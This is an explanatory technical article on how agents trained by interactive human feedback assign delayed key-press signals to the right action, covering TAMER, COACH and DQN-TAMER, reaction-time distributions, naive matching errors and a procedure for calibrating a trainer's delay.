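# Delayed human feedback and assigning credit to the right agent action

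## Why a feedback signal does not say which action it judges

A person can teach a computer program or a robot by watching it work and signalling when it does well or badly. The teacher does not need to be able to program or to perform the task. Two keys, one for "good" and one for "bad", are enough. Researchers call the method interactive shaping, after a practice in animal training, and have used it to teach programs to play Tetris and robots to follow a ball.

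Each key press gives the learner a value and a time of arrival, but not the action the person was judging. The press normally comes a few tenths of a second or more after that action. A learner that acts slowly is still performing the action when the press arrives, but a fast one has since taken other actions, perhaps many, and has to work out which of its recent actions the press was about.

### Trainers, agents and time steps

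The learner is an *agent*, a program that makes one decision after another. In each *time step*, it observes a *state*, which describes its situation (such as a car's position and speed), and takes one *action*, such as accelerating to the left. It picks an action in each state by following a rule called its *policy*, which training is meant to improve. A person called the *trainer* watches the agent and gives *feedback signals*, which are reactions that judge its recent behavior. The action the trainer had in mind when giving a signal is the *target action*.

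*Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) defines the learning problem roughly as follows. The agent receives a sequence of states, can act in each, and occasionally receives a positive or negative number that correlates with the trainer's assessment of recent behavior. From these it has to find the best policy it can. The definition does not specify which recent actions the trainer was assessing.

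### Credit assignment with and without a trainer

Most reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with such agents, does without a trainer. A programmer writes a reward function, which returns a number after each action, and the agent looks for the policy that collects the most reward. The usual measure is a discounted sum,

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the reward for the current action, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much later rewards count. When the reward comes from code, programmers rarely set γ below 0.9, according to Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*. At 0.9 a reward twenty steps away still counts for about 12% of its face value, and at 0.99 for about 82%.

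Any earlier action may therefore have contributed to a reward. In checkers, the standard example, the reward is zero until the game ends, so an agent that loses after forty moves has a single bad score and no indication of which moves caused it. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, described this problem, called *credit assignment*, in 1961. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) defines it as learning how much an action influences an outcome from a finite amount of experience. Its example is an agent that makes a series of two-way choices, of which only the first determines whether it gets the reward. The later choices are closer in time to the reward but don't affect it, and the agent can only find out which choice mattered by trying different ones.

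Knox and Stone (2009) argued that an attentive human trainer removes most of this difficulty. The trainer understands the task, can foresee roughly where an action leads, and judges it with those consequences in mind soon after seeing it. A companion paper, *Design Principles for Creating Human-Shapable Agents* (Knox, Fasel and Stone, 2009), returns to checkers to illustrate this. A trainer may press "bad" after a move that loses no piece, because she knows that it will lose the game later. The signal already reflects the long-term effect, so the agent does not need to trace it through forty moves.

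If that is right, a feedback signal is a label on an action, and learning from it is an ordinary supervised problem, in which a program fits a function to examples with known answers. The only uncertainty is which action from the last second or so the label belongs to. Knox and Stone built their system TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement) on this reading. A TAMER agent learns to predict the trainer's feedback and picks the action with the highest prediction, without looking ahead (γ = 0 in the notation above).

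The first evidence came from Tetris, where nine people trained agents that cleared about 66 lines per game by the third game. Other methods reached hundreds of thousands of lines, but only after thousands of games, and they had learned nothing by the third. The result supports the claim that people's judgments take account of long-term effects. But Tetris is slow enough that trainers could easily judge each piece as it landed, so the result provides little evidence about matching feedback to a fast agent's individual actions.

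In the 2014 article, Knox and Stone tested the short-sighted reading directly by varying γ. In one task, a simulated robot had to reach a goal in a 30-cell grid-world maze. Agents that considered only immediate feedback did best, and performance collapsed as γ approached 1. This happened because trainers tend to give more positive than negative feedback, and 86.6% of them created what the article calls positive circuits, loops around which the feedback adds up to more than zero. An agent that counts future feedback collects more of it by repeating such a loop than by reaching the goal, which ends the episode and the praise.

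So human feedback works poorly as a reward to be summed over time, at least in tasks that end at a goal. But agents with γ = 0.99 also learned well when reaching the goal sent them back to the start and the task continued, which weakens the case for γ = 0. These agents showed signs of having learned where the goal was, rather than the exact route. An agent with γ = 0 cannot do that, because its trainer can teach it a policy but not the policy's purpose, and has to manage its behavior step by step.

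### Where the argument fails

Human feedback is easier to match to an action when the trainer is attentive and can judge the action soon after it happens. Knox and Stone end their 2009 paper by noting that a different approach might be needed for tasks in which the trainer cannot always see the agent's behavior or the results come late. For example, the trainer of an agent that invests money may have no opinion of a purchase until the price has moved. By then the agent has made many other trades, so her "bad" is as ambiguous as a reward computed by code. The same problem arises when a robot breaks something behind a shelf and comes back into view a minute later.

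Trainers also can't always see what an agent bases its actions on. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017), MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues trained a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera, to approach or avoid a pink ball. The trainer could see the robot and the ball but not the image features the robot used to choose its actions. A trainer in that position may scold the robot for ignoring a ball that never appeared in its camera image. Perfect timing would not help, because the trainer is judging a situation that the robot did not observe.

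Some feedback is only about future actions. Knox and colleagues describe a dog owner who shouts "No!" at a dog that is staring at a cupcake. The owner objects to what the dog may do next, not to the staring. They cite an experiment by Andrea Thomaz and Cynthia Breazeal in which people trained an agent in a simulated kitchen and could attach rewards to particular objects. When the agent faced an empty bowl or tray, 15 of 18 people rewarded that object although the agent had never touched it. Interviews confirmed that many were encouraging an action they expected. Knox and colleagues saw no obvious way to divide credit between past and future actions, and suggested looking for cues from the trainer that would distinguish the two.

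A signal may also judge more than one action. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi (2020) point out in *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* that it can refer to a single state or to a whole sequence. The TurtleBot's trainer deliberately rewarded a sequence. After teaching the robot to follow the ball, the trainer used the ball to lead it to a cylinder, then gave one large reward for all the turning, driving and stopping on the way. A TAMER agent could not learn from this because it looks for the behavior being judged within a short window. COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), the method MacGlashan and colleagues had designed, could apply a signal to a long stretch of past behavior, and it learned the task.

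Their paper also gives reason to doubt that the signal is a stable label. They asked people online to train a virtual dog, rating each step on a scale from −50 to 50. Everyone rated the same first step of the same mediocre route. Those who had previously watched the dog behave badly gave it 9.8 on average, while those who had already watched it take this route gave it −18.3. People were judging improvement, which matters a good deal for how an agent should use the ratings. It doesn't change the timing question, though, because the raters still had one particular step in mind.

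### What the delay consists of

When the trainer sees the behavior and judges it promptly, the remaining uncertainty comes from the time the trainer takes to see the action, judge it and move a finger, and the time the equipment takes to register the press.

Woods, Wyma and colleagues (2015), in *Factors influencing the latency of simple reaction time*, measured a version of this chain that involves no judging. They had 1,469 adults in New Zealand press a mouse button as fast as they could when a bull's-eye appeared on a screen. Their reaction time averaged 231 ms, or 213 ms after subtracting equipment lag. A separate finger-tapping test showed how long each person needed to start a movement, which left about 131 ms for detecting the bull's-eye. Older people were slower by roughly half a millisecond per year of age, and the slowing was in the movement. These reaction times are close to the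 shortest we could expect from a trainer.

Judging the action adds to the delay. Woods, Wyma and colleagues (2015), in *Age-related slowing of response selection and production*, used a task slightly closer to a trainer's, in which people pressed one button for a target letter and another for letters that differed from it in color, shape or both. But the experimenters had fixed the right answer in advance, whereas a trainer has to judge for herself. Knox and colleagues compare her job to visual search, in which people scan a display before they respond. William Hockley found in 1984 that responses in visual search slow down as the number of items on display grows. Judging is probably the part of the delay that varies most from task to task. A trainer may also wait to see how a maneuver turns out, which adds the length of the maneuver to the delay.

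The equipment also adds delay, called *system latency*, which is easy to overlook. Woods and colleagues chose fast components, but the monitor still added 11 ms and the mouse 7 ms. They note that hardware can add up to 100 ms. *Realistic precision and accuracy of online experiment platforms, web browsers, and devices* (Anwyl-Irvine, Dalmaijer and colleagues, 2020) tested ordinary equipment. A robotic finger pressed a key at a set time after a white square appeared, on two desktops and two laptops running four web platforms for psychology experiments. The recorded reaction times were 71 to 87 ms too long on average, depending on the platform. A builder can measure a constant lag once and subtract it, but variation around the average is harder to correct. The standard deviation ranged from 8 to 28 ms across platforms.

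### How fast the agent acts

MacGlashan and colleagues give a typical delay of 0.2 to 0.8 seconds for feedback to an agent as a whole. How much this delay matters depends on how much the agent does in the meantime. The table compares this range with the time steps of five tasks in which people have trained agents.

| Task | Length of one time step | Time steps in a delay of 0.2 to 0.8 s |
|---|---|---|
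| Tetris (placing one piece) | over 1 s | less than 1 |
| Grid world | about 800 ms | 0.25 to 1 |
| Mountain Car | about 150 ms | about 1 to 5 |
| TurtleBot | 33 ms | 6 to 24 |
| Prosthetic arm | 5 ms | 40 to 160 |

In Tetris, a trainer who reacts half a second after a piece lands gives feedback while that placement is still the latest action, so the agent can credit the feedback to it. Credit is nearly as reliable in the grid world, although a slow reaction can arrive during the next step. In Mountain Car, where a simulated car must rock back and forth in a valley to gain enough momentum to climb out, the same half-second reaction arrives three steps late, when the car may already be accelerating the other way. On the TurtleBot, it arrives 15 steps late. System latency alone, at around 80 ms, would delay feedback to that robot by two steps.

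Knowing that feedback arrives between 0.2 and 0.8 seconds after the action it judges is not enough to identify that action. Nobody reacts in under 0.2 seconds, so the most recent actions can be ruled out, but the remaining 0.6-second window contains four time steps in Mountain Car, about 18 on the TurtleBot and 120 on the prosthetic arm. The signal could be judging the action at any of them.

In Knox and Stone's experience, people can label specific actions when steps are several seconds apart, but not when the agent takes several steps per second. They had not measured where between these speeds the threshold lies. Slowing the agent down is possible in a simulation, though it may change the nature of the task. It may not be possible with a helicopter in flight.

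A builder whose agent is on the wrong side of that threshold can model the delay. TAMER does this by estimating how long trainers take to respond and calculating how likely each recent step is to be the target. A simpler option is to spread the credit with an eligibility trace. The agent keeps a record of its past actions that fades exponentially, and each signal updates all of them, with smaller updates for older ones. The builder can also change the interaction to remove most of the ambiguity. The virtual dog's trainers rated every step before the dog took another, so the target was clear, but the dog could move only as fast as people could rate it.

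## What goes wrong when feedback is credited to the latest action

The simplest way to use a feedback signal is to credit all of it to whatever the agent is doing when the signal arrives. This rule, called *naive matching*, requires no knowledge of the trainer's delay, and it is correct when there is no delay. Tests often have no delay because researchers commonly replace the human trainer with a program. Huang, Aronson and Short (2024) reviewed 18 papers on robots that learn from feedback in *Modeling Variation in Human Feedback with User Inputs*. Thirteen used simulated trainers, most of which responded instantly and without error. A system that uses naive matching can pass such tests without being exposed to delayed feedback until a person trains it.

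### What the agent learns

Suppose the trainer judges every action as good (+1) or bad (−1), and write h(t) for her judgment of the action at time step t. Her signal arrives d steps later with probability p_d. These probabilities together are the *delay distribution*. A signal that arrives during step t therefore judges the current action with probability p₀, the previous action with probability p₁, and so on. Over many signals, naive matching gives the action at step t an average label of

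p₀h(t) + p₁h(t−1) + p₂h(t−2) + …

Only the first term is about the action itself, and the rest are judgments of earlier actions. The formula still holds if the trainer gives no feedback on some actions, as long as she skips good and bad ones equally often and reacts equally fast to both.

A TAMER agent that uses naive matching to train its *feedback model* (the function that predicts the trainer's feedback) learns to predict these averages instead of the trainer's actual judgments.

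If feedback arrives 0, 1 or 2 steps late with probabilities 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, crediting it to the latest action assigns 70% of signals to the wrong action. The harm this does depends on the order in which good and bad actions occur.

Suppose first that each action is good or bad regardless of what came before, and that half of them are good. The judgments of earlier actions cancel out on average, so a good action averages 0.3 and a bad one −0.3. The gap between them shrinks from 2 to 0.6. The agent can still learn, but it needs more feedback. With no delay, a consistent trainer could show which of two actions is better with one signal for each. Here it takes about 20 signals for each before the gap is twice its standard error, a common threshold for telling a real difference from chance.

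The labels also drift upward as the agent improves. If 80% of its actions are good, the earlier judgments average 0.6 and add 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 to every label. A good action now gets 0.72 and a bad one gets 0.12, so even bad actions get a slightly positive label. An agent that picks the action with the highest predicted label can still choose good actions, but one that repeats any action with a positive label will repeat bad ones too.

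Now suppose that good and bad actions strictly alternate. This happens when an agent in a maze moves back and forth between two neighboring squares, A on the left and B on the right, with the goal further to the right. Moving from A to B is good, and moving back is bad. The label for the good move is

0.3 − 0.6 + 0.1 = −0.2

and the label for the bad move is +0.2. The signs have reversed, because most signals arrive one step late and one step earlier the agent was doing the opposite.

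### When a reversed label leads to a wrong choice

The agent might still escape the loop. If it tries moving right from B, it gets 0.3 + 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.8 for that step, compared with 0.2 for moving left. The two moves follow the same history, so their labels differ only in the first term of the formula, and the gap is again 0.6. More generally, if an agent chooses its actions from the current state alone and compares actions it has tried in that state, naive matching shrinks the gap between them to p₀ times its true size but does not reverse it.

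This can fail in practice for two reasons. First, the agent may never try the better action. If its predictions start at zero, moving left from B, predicted at +0.2, looks better than moving right, which is still at zero because the agent has not tried it. Second, few agents treat each state separately. In any large task, the feedback model generalizes from features of the state and action, so it pools steps with different histories. A model that did not distinguish A from B would learn that moving right is bad.

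For a fast agent, even the shrunken gap disappears. The TurtleBot takes about six actions before anyone can react, so p₀ is zero. Each action's label then contains information only about what the robot did earlier. Naive matching can work on such a robot only if neighboring actions are usually alike.

### How long behavior has to last

The latest action is often similar to the one the person meant to judge. A robot following a ball may turn left for several seconds, which is dozens of time steps. Late feedback is then credited to the wrong step but the right kind of action, so it does little harm.

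To see how little, suppose the agent acts well for n steps, then badly for n steps, and so on. Just after it switches from bad to good, its first good step gets 0.3 − 0.6 − 0.1 = −0.4, because most of the signals arriving then judge the bad steps before it. The second good step gets 0.3 + 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.8, and every later one gets the full 1. Averaged over the run, the label for a good step is

1 − 2 × (mean delay ÷ length of run)

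provided that the run is at least as long as the longest delay. The mean delay here is 0.8 steps, so runs of 10 steps give 0.84. The table compares the different patterns.

| Order of good and bad actions | Average label for a good action | Average label for a bad action | Gap as a share of its true size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, half good | +0.30 | −0.30 | 30% |
| Independent, 80% good | +0.72 | +0.12 | 30% |
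| Strictly alternating | −0.20 | +0.20 | −20% |
| Runs of 2 steps | +0.20 | −0.20 | 20% |
| Runs of 10 steps | +0.84 | −0.84 | 84% |

The formula also works in seconds, so it is a useful rule of thumb. The result depends on how long a stretch of behavior lasts compared with the delay. With a mean delay of half a second, in the middle of the range that MacGlashan and colleagues give, stretches of one second produce labels that average zero, and stretches of five seconds produce 80% of the true gap.

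Some trainers respond more slowly. Fang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *CHARM*, asked 46 people to rate simulated robot arms assembling a nut and preparing coffee. Response times clustered around one second, which would double both durations, to two and ten seconds. But the robot paused every 30 actions and prompted people to choose one of five ratings, so these times may not match those of someone pressing a key while a robot keeps moving.

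An average over the run also hides that the errors always fall on the first steps after a change in behavior. If a robot driving toward a wall turns away just in time, the trainer's "bad" for the approach arrives during the turn, so the turn gets −0.4. If the robot starts to go wrong after driving well, its first bad step gets +0.4 from praise meant for the good driving.

More training does not average these errors out, because a correction always follows a mistake and so tends to receive the negative feedback meant for that mistake. The turn still scores better than driving on, which gets −1 after a run of bad steps. But an agent that responds to a negative label by trying something else will abandon the turn, even though it was the robot's most useful action.

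### A test with a simulated trainer

In *DQN-TAMER*, Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2018) ran a controlled test of naive matching with the delay probabilities from the example above. In their main task, Maze, the agent started five steps from the goal in an 8-by-8 grid with walls. It received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and lost 0.01 for every step. A simulated trainer gave +1 when a move brought the agent closer to the goal and −1 otherwise. The researchers could switch the trainer's delay on and off and vary how often it gave feedback.

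The experiments started from a deep Q-network (DQN), a standard method that uses a neural network to estimate the total reward each action will lead to. One version learned only from the maze's own reward. Another added the trainer's feedback to the reward for the step at which the feedback arrived, an approach called naive matching. The results were averaged over 30 runs, excluding the extremes.

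The agent that received feedback did better than the one that received none when the feedback was immediate, but the two performed about equally when it was delayed by an average of less than one step.

Earlier in the paper, Arakawa and colleagues make a stronger claim, that feedback could have "negative" effects on an agent that ignores the delay. The Maze experiment did not show this, since the agent with delayed feedback did no worse than an agent with none. The arithmetic above shows that harm is possible, but two features of the experiment probably limited it. The agent still received the maze's own reward on time. A DQN also values an action partly by the rewards expected after it, so when feedback is credited to the next action by mistake, some of it still reaches the action that led there. An agent such as TAMER, which learns from human feedback alone and does not look ahead, has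 neither protection.

The paper's own method, DQN-TAMER, uses separate networks to estimate future reward and predict the trainer's feedback. The agent picks the action with the highest weighted sum of the two, and the weight on feedback decreases over time. When feedback arrives, the agent gives the last three steps the same label and trains the feedback network on them.

DQN-TAMER treated delays of 0, 1 and 2 steps as equally likely, but the simulated trainer's actual probabilities were 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. The researchers chose this mismatch because someone training a real agent would not know the true distribution. They took the assumption of equal probabilities from *Deep TAMER* (2017), a neural-network version of TAMER that in one setting treated every delay from 0.28 to 4 seconds as equally likely. DQN-TAMER still outperformed the other methods despite the mismatch.

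The worked example suggests why a wrong distribution can be good enough. With flat credit, each action also receives the signals that arrive during the next two steps, including the one that judges it. If the agent keeps acting well after a correction, the correction's average label rises from −0.4 to about +0.47. Flat credit helps much less when actions change at every step. When actions are independent, the gap grows only from 30% to 33% of its true size, and when they strictly alternate, a good action still gets slightly less than zero (−0.07).

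So the delay assumption may not account for much of DQN-TAMER's success. Unlike naive matching, the method also has a separate feedback network and a fading weight, and the experiment did not test these changes separately. A Deep TAMER agent, which used the same flat credit but ignored the maze's reward, did particularly poorly when feedback was rare.

The evidence on delay also comes from Maze alone. The researchers used a second task, Taxi, in which the agent picks up a passenger and drives to a destination, to study what happens when the trainer leaves after 30 episodes. They did not report a comparison with and without delay for Taxi.

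### Evidence from other experiments

Huang and colleagues later tested different feedback delays in Taxi. They trained an agent that combined TAMER with Q-learning, the method on which DQN is based, and delayed a simulated trainer's otherwise perfect feedback by a set number of steps. Longer delays slowed learning. They had chosen TAMER partly because it can handle delayed feedback, so the result suggests that delay can slow learning even with a method designed to handle it. They trained only five agents at each setting, for 2,000 episodes each.

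The clearest recent test of this mechanism comes from *Structural Equivalence and Learning Dynamics in Delayed Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Sintes, Bušić and Zhu, 2026), which used rewards from code rather than a human trainer. Two agents crossed a grid through a narrow corridor to reach their targets, and each reward arrived a fixed number of steps late. Q-learning agents that credited the reward to their current action learned less efficiently. Agents that kept each action in memory until its reward arrived learned as well as if there had been no delay, so wrong credit was the whole problem in that task. But this fix moved every reward back by the same number of steps, and a person's delay varies from one signal to the next.

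Sintes and colleagues also found a fault that is easy to introduce by accident. In one version, the agents stopped learning as soon as an episode ended, so they missed any rewards that had not yet arrived, including the large one for reaching the targets. Their performance fell severely. A human trainer's praise for the winning move will also tend to arrive after the episode ends. If the next episode starts immediately, naive matching credits that praise to the new episode's first action. A builder can avoid both errors by pausing between episodes and accepting feedback on the finished episode during the pause.

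Delay also harms learning when the trainer takes control of the agent instead of pressing a key. Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, trained a simulated humanoid to imitate an expert program that took over when the humanoid made mistakes. With equal amounts of data, the humanoid earned a reward of 4,165 when the expert took over promptly, 3,714 with an average delay and 3,343 with a long one. The cause is different here, because the expert's actions were correct whenever it took over. When it took over late, it showed the humanoid how to recover from mistakes but not how to avoid them.

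Delay hurt in all of these experiments, but they used programs in place of human trainers, so they don't show how much harm naive matching does when a real person trains the agent. A survey, *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021), found it unclear how crucial it is to solve the problem. The rule of thumb above suggests that the answer varies by task. Naive matching should be adequate for a robot that turns in one direction for ten seconds at a time, but useless for one that changes direction twice a second.

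To apply the rule, a builder needs to know the trainer's delay, but crediting feedback to the latest action can distort the measurement of that delay too. Huang and colleagues had 22 people judge a robot arm learning to put a cup over a small ball-shaped robot. They measured each person's delay from the start of the arm's most recent action. Most actions lasted 1.2 seconds, so if someone took 1.5 seconds to respond and the arm had already begun its next action, the recorded delay was 0.3 seconds or less. They acknowledge that feedback may not always refer to the latest action, but argue that most responses came within the length of one action. Their measure could not have revealed many of the exceptions, because it resets every time the arm starts a new action. Asking people to estimate their own delay would not have been reliable either, since seven of the 22 put it at about a hundredth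 of a second or less, which is far faster than anyone can react.

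## How long people take to react, and how to measure it

To measure a trainer's delay, an experimenter has to know which event the trainer was reacting to. Psychologists make this clear by showing people one thing at a time and recording when they respond. The measured times are reliable, but the tasks are simpler than training an agent. Studies with robots are more like a trainer's work, though few time the trainer's key presses. Many of the delays in papers about learning agents are settings that a designer chose.

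### The shape of reaction times

Most of a person's reaction times are fairly close to their fastest, but some are much longer, so a graph of how often each time occurs rises steeply on the left and has a long tail on the right. William Hockley's 1984 experiment shows how this shape changes as a task gets harder. Knox and Stone reproduce a page from Hockley's paper in their own 2009 paper.

Hockley compared visual search with memory search, in which people held a short list in mind and decided whether a given item was on it. He modeled each reaction time as the sum of two random parts. One part follows a normal (bell-shaped) curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The other follows an exponential curve with mean τ, so it is usually short but occasionally long. The average reaction time is μ + τ, and the variance is σ² + τ². Roughly, μ sets where most of the times lie, and τ sets the length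 of the tail of slow responses.

People slowed down in both tasks as the number of items grew. In visual search, most of the increase was in μ, so even the fastest responses came later. In memory search, μ rose a little and τ rose much more, so the fastest responses were about as fast as before, but the slow ones became slower and more common.

A builder has to handle these two changes differently. Suppose a trainer's reaction times have μ = 0.4, σ = 0.05 and τ = 0.2 seconds, for an average of 0.6, and a harder task raises the average to 0.8. If the increase is all in μ, almost no presses arrive within half a second of the action, and about 1% take longer than 1.5 seconds. If it is all in τ, 22% still arrive within half a second, and 6% take longer than 1.5 seconds. Moving every signal back by another 0.2 seconds corrects the increase in μ, but no single shift corrects an increase in τ, because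 a larger τ delays the slow presses much more than the quick ones.

It isn't clear which pattern a trainer's judgments follow. Looking for a fault in a busy scene resembles visual search, while checking a move against learned rules is closer to memory search. Hockley's tasks had right answers and no moving agent, so his response times probably don't carry over to training. The skewed shape of their distribution probably does.

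### Where 0.2 to 0.8 seconds comes from

MacGlashan and colleagues give 0.2 to 0.8 seconds as the typical delay of human feedback, citing W. Bradley Knox's 2012 dissertation, *Learning from human-generated reward*. Knox, Stone and Breazeal used TAMER to train Nexi, a wheeled robot with a humanlike upper body. Their paper, *Training a Robot via Human Feedback* (2013), cites the dissertation for the same range but describes it as a uniform distribution that past work had "employed", meaning that TAMER treated every delay in the range as equally likely.

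The range of 0.2 to 0.8 seconds sounds like an assumption, not a finding. The dissertation's abstract describes two psychological studies of trainers, one that changed the role trainers believed they had and one in which the agent misbehaved on purpose at set times, but it mentions no measurement of delay. Knox and Stone's 2009 paper used a similar distribution for Mountain Car, from 0.2 to 0.6 seconds. They took the lower limit from Hockley's graphs and reported no timings of their own trainers. Most likely, 0.2 to 0.8 seconds began as a sensible setting based on laboratory data, and later papers cited it as a fact about people.

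The lower limit is reasonable for a press that involves a judgment, since people in Woods and colleagues' study averaged 213 ms with nothing to judge. The upper limit is more doubtful because a skewed distribution has no sharp cutoff. In the example with an average of 0.6 seconds, 14% of presses take longer than 0.8 seconds, and a uniform distribution that stops there gives the right action no credit for those presses. According to the 2021 survey *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback*, the best choice of distribution "remains unclear and largely unexplored".

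### Measurements with robots

In *Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Human Control and Feedback*, Mathewson and Pilarski (2017) report a delay of about 660 ms, or about 20 time steps, measured from muscle signals rather than key presses. The 13 participants worked with a simulated Nao, a small humanoid robot, whose right arm bent and straightened in a fixed cycle. Each person wore a band of sensors on one forearm and flexed that wrist whenever the robot's right arm bent. The delay is the time by which the muscle signal lagged behind that arm. A learning agent used the signal to make the robot's left arm copy its right.

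The figure is rough even as a measurement of muscles. Mathewson and Pilarski read the 20 steps off a graph of everyone's signals. The agent updated 33 times a second, so 20 steps last about 606 ms, and the published 660 ms seems to come from counting 33 ms per step. The system also averaged each signal over time, which adds lag, but the arm repeated the same movement 13 times, so people could learn to anticipate it.

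In some sessions people also pressed keys to reward or punish the robot, and they gave noticeably less feedback while the arm was moving between its two positions. Distraction explains some of this, since they were adjusting their wrists at the same time, but Mathewson and Pilarski concluded that people wait for the robot to become stable before they judge it. A test of reaction speed alone would not detect this wait.

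More recent studies measure other delays. Fang and colleagues' response times of about one second come from people answering a prompt. *Robot Error Awareness Through Human Reactions* (2025) compared two systems for detecting a robot's errors and found that a proactive one did so with 20% less delay than a reactive one. That delay ends when the system detects the error, so it doesn't measure how long the person took to react.

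### Settings chosen by designers

Without a measured distribution of reaction times, designers pick a delay and see whether the agent learns. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, Arumugam, Lee and colleagues (2019) did this in the video game Minecraft with a neural-network version of COACH. They credited each signal to the action one time step earlier, a delay of just over a second, and reported that this was "successful". The table lists such choices alongside the two measurements from people judging or following a robot.

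| Delay | Task | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 to 0.6 s | Mountain Car (TAMER) | Designers' choice of range |
| 0.2 to 0.8 s | Nexi and TurtleBot (TAMER) | Designers' choice of range |
| 0.198 s | TurtleBot (COACH) | Designers' choice of a six-step shift |
| Just over 1 s | Minecraft | Designers' choice of a one-step shift |
| Up to 4 s | Atari Bowling | Designers' choice of range |
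| About 0.6 s | Simulated Nao | Measured lag of a muscle signal behind a moving arm |
| About 1 s | Simulated robot arms | Measured time to choose a rating after a prompt |

An agent can learn well with the wrong delay setting. In one experiment, MacGlashan and colleagues had a single trainer, a co-author of the paper, train a TurtleBot with both COACH and TAMER. COACH moved every feedback signal back by 0.198 seconds, while TAMER spread each signal over 0.2 to 0.8 seconds. With both methods, the robot learned to follow a ball, hide from it and keep a certain distance from it. The two settings contradict each other, so at least one was wrong for this trainer.

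COACH could tolerate an inaccurate shift because it also used an eligibility trace, which passed part of each ordinary signal to older actions, with the weight falling by 5% for each further step back. On average, the credited action was 19 steps older than the shift alone implies, which puts it about 0.8 seconds before the signal. Without the trace, an agent using the same 0.198-second shift would credit almost every signal to an action the trainer had not yet had time to judge.

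In Minecraft, the time steps are too long to show the trainer's exact delay. If steps last just over a second, a press that comes about 0.6 to 1.5 seconds after the event the trainer is judging will most likely fall in the next step. A one-step shift would therefore work about equally well for quick and slow trainers.

The range used for Atari Bowling, a video game, is so wide that it would include the target action for nearly any trainer. It may also suit the game, because people can watch the ball roll before judging the throw. The *Deep TAMER* agent outplayed people after 15 minutes of feedback, but this success is little evidence of when its trainers pressed the keys. Arumugam and colleagues call the delay specific to the trainer and the task, which is a good reason to check any of these values before reusing it.

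### Feedback that arrives early

All of these settings assume that feedback comes after the behavior it judges, but people often give it beforehand. In the kitchen experiment from *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006) asked people to teach Sophie, a simulated robot, to bake a cake. They clearly told participants that their messages to Sophie were feedback, but many still used them as hints about what to do next, for example by rewarding an empty bowl or tray.

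Eight of the 18 people attached fewer than half of their object rewards to the last object Sophie had used. Confusion may explain some of this, since several people said in interviews that they hadn't understood what the object messages meant. We also can't tell from the experiment how early the hints came, which a builder would need to know to include them in a delay distribution.

Suppose Sophie has just put the eggs in the wrong place and is turning toward the bowl. The trainer presses "good" 0.3 seconds before Sophie picks up the bowl, so the delay is −0.3 seconds. An agent that credits actions from 0.2 to 0.8 seconds before the signal will apply the praise to misplacing the eggs. Picking up the bowl, which is the action the trainer wanted, gets no credit. The weighting rule in *Deep TAMER*, for example, gives zero weight to any action that starts after the signal.

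A trainer can also be early without meaning to give a hint. If a robot rolls steadily toward a wall, she can prepare her "bad" and press at the moment of impact, or just before it. The limit of 0.2 seconds applies to surprises, and much of what an agent does is predictable. Allowing short and negative delays would cover these presses, but a "good" between two actions could then be late praise for the first or early encouragement for the second, and its timing alone would not be enough to tell which.

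### Calibrating a trainer

An experimenter can measure a trainer's delay by making the agent do something plainly wrong or plainly right at known but irregular times during its task, such as driving away from the ball or turning straight toward it. Knox's dissertation offers a precedent, an agent that misbehaved on purpose, although he used it to study how trainers changed their behavior.

The gaps between events should vary so that the trainer can't predict the next one, and they should be longer than any plausible reaction time so that each press can belong to only one event. Random gaps of 8 to 16 seconds give about 50 events in ten minutes. Between events, the agent should do nothing notable, so that the trainer has little other reason to press. She should use the same keys and have the same workload as in real training. Some of Mathewson and Pilarski's participants found it hard to control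 the robot and judge it at the same time, so a test of judging alone could make a trainer seem faster than she will be in real training.

Planted mistakes can also affect the training that follows. People who had watched MacGlashan and colleagues' virtual dog behave badly gave it more generous feedback afterwards. Mixing in good events and keeping the calibration short should limit this.

A reaction should be timed from when the event becomes visible, which may be well after the program issues the command. The robot Nexi, for example, had to accelerate whenever it changed actions, so its trainer saw each new action begin after the software had started it. Knox and colleagues found that this delay could cause feedback to be credited to the wrong action, and they made each action last 1.5 or 2.5 seconds so that the trainer could direct her feedback at the action she saw. A high-speed camera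 that films both the robot and the trainer's finger records both times on the same clock. With a simulated agent, the software can log when it draws the event and when it receives the key press, and the builder can measure the screen and keyboard lag separately.

Subtracting that system latency leaves the person's own reaction time, which the builder can compare between people and reuse with other equipment. But the gaps in the agent's log include the equipment's delay, so before using the reaction time to assign credit, the builder has to add back the latency of the system used for training.

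A press counts as a reaction if it has the right sign and comes within, say, three seconds after an event. An event with no such press is a miss. A press with no event before it is a false alarm, and so is one that follows a surprise event too quickly for anyone to have judged it. Misses and false alarms give no usable delay, so the builder should leave them out of the fit but still count them. If someone presses once a minute for no apparent reason, about 5% of the three-second windows will contain a stray press, and some of those presses will be counted as reactions.

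The table works through a small set of invented times, with a system latency of 80 ms.

| Event | Logged gap (ms) | After subtracting latency (ms) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 560 | 480 | Keep |
| 2 | 490 | 410 | Keep |
| 3 | 860 | 780 | Keep |
| 4 | 100 | 20 | Discard as a false alarm |
| 5 | 530 | 450 | Keep |
| 6 | 1,240 | 1,160 | Keep |
| 7 | No press | – | Discard as a miss |
| 8 | 590 | 510 | Keep |
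| 9 | 460 | 380 | Keep |
| 10 | 720 | 640 | Keep |
| 11 | 510 | 430 | Keep |
| 12 | 640 | 560 | Keep |

**Fitting a distribution.** The ten remaining times have a mean of 580 ms and a standard deviation of 224 ms. To fit Hockley's model, the builder also needs a measure of skew. In that model, the average cubed distance from the mean equals 2τ³. Here it is about 18.3 million, which gives

τ = ∛(18.3 million ÷ 2) ≈ 209 ms

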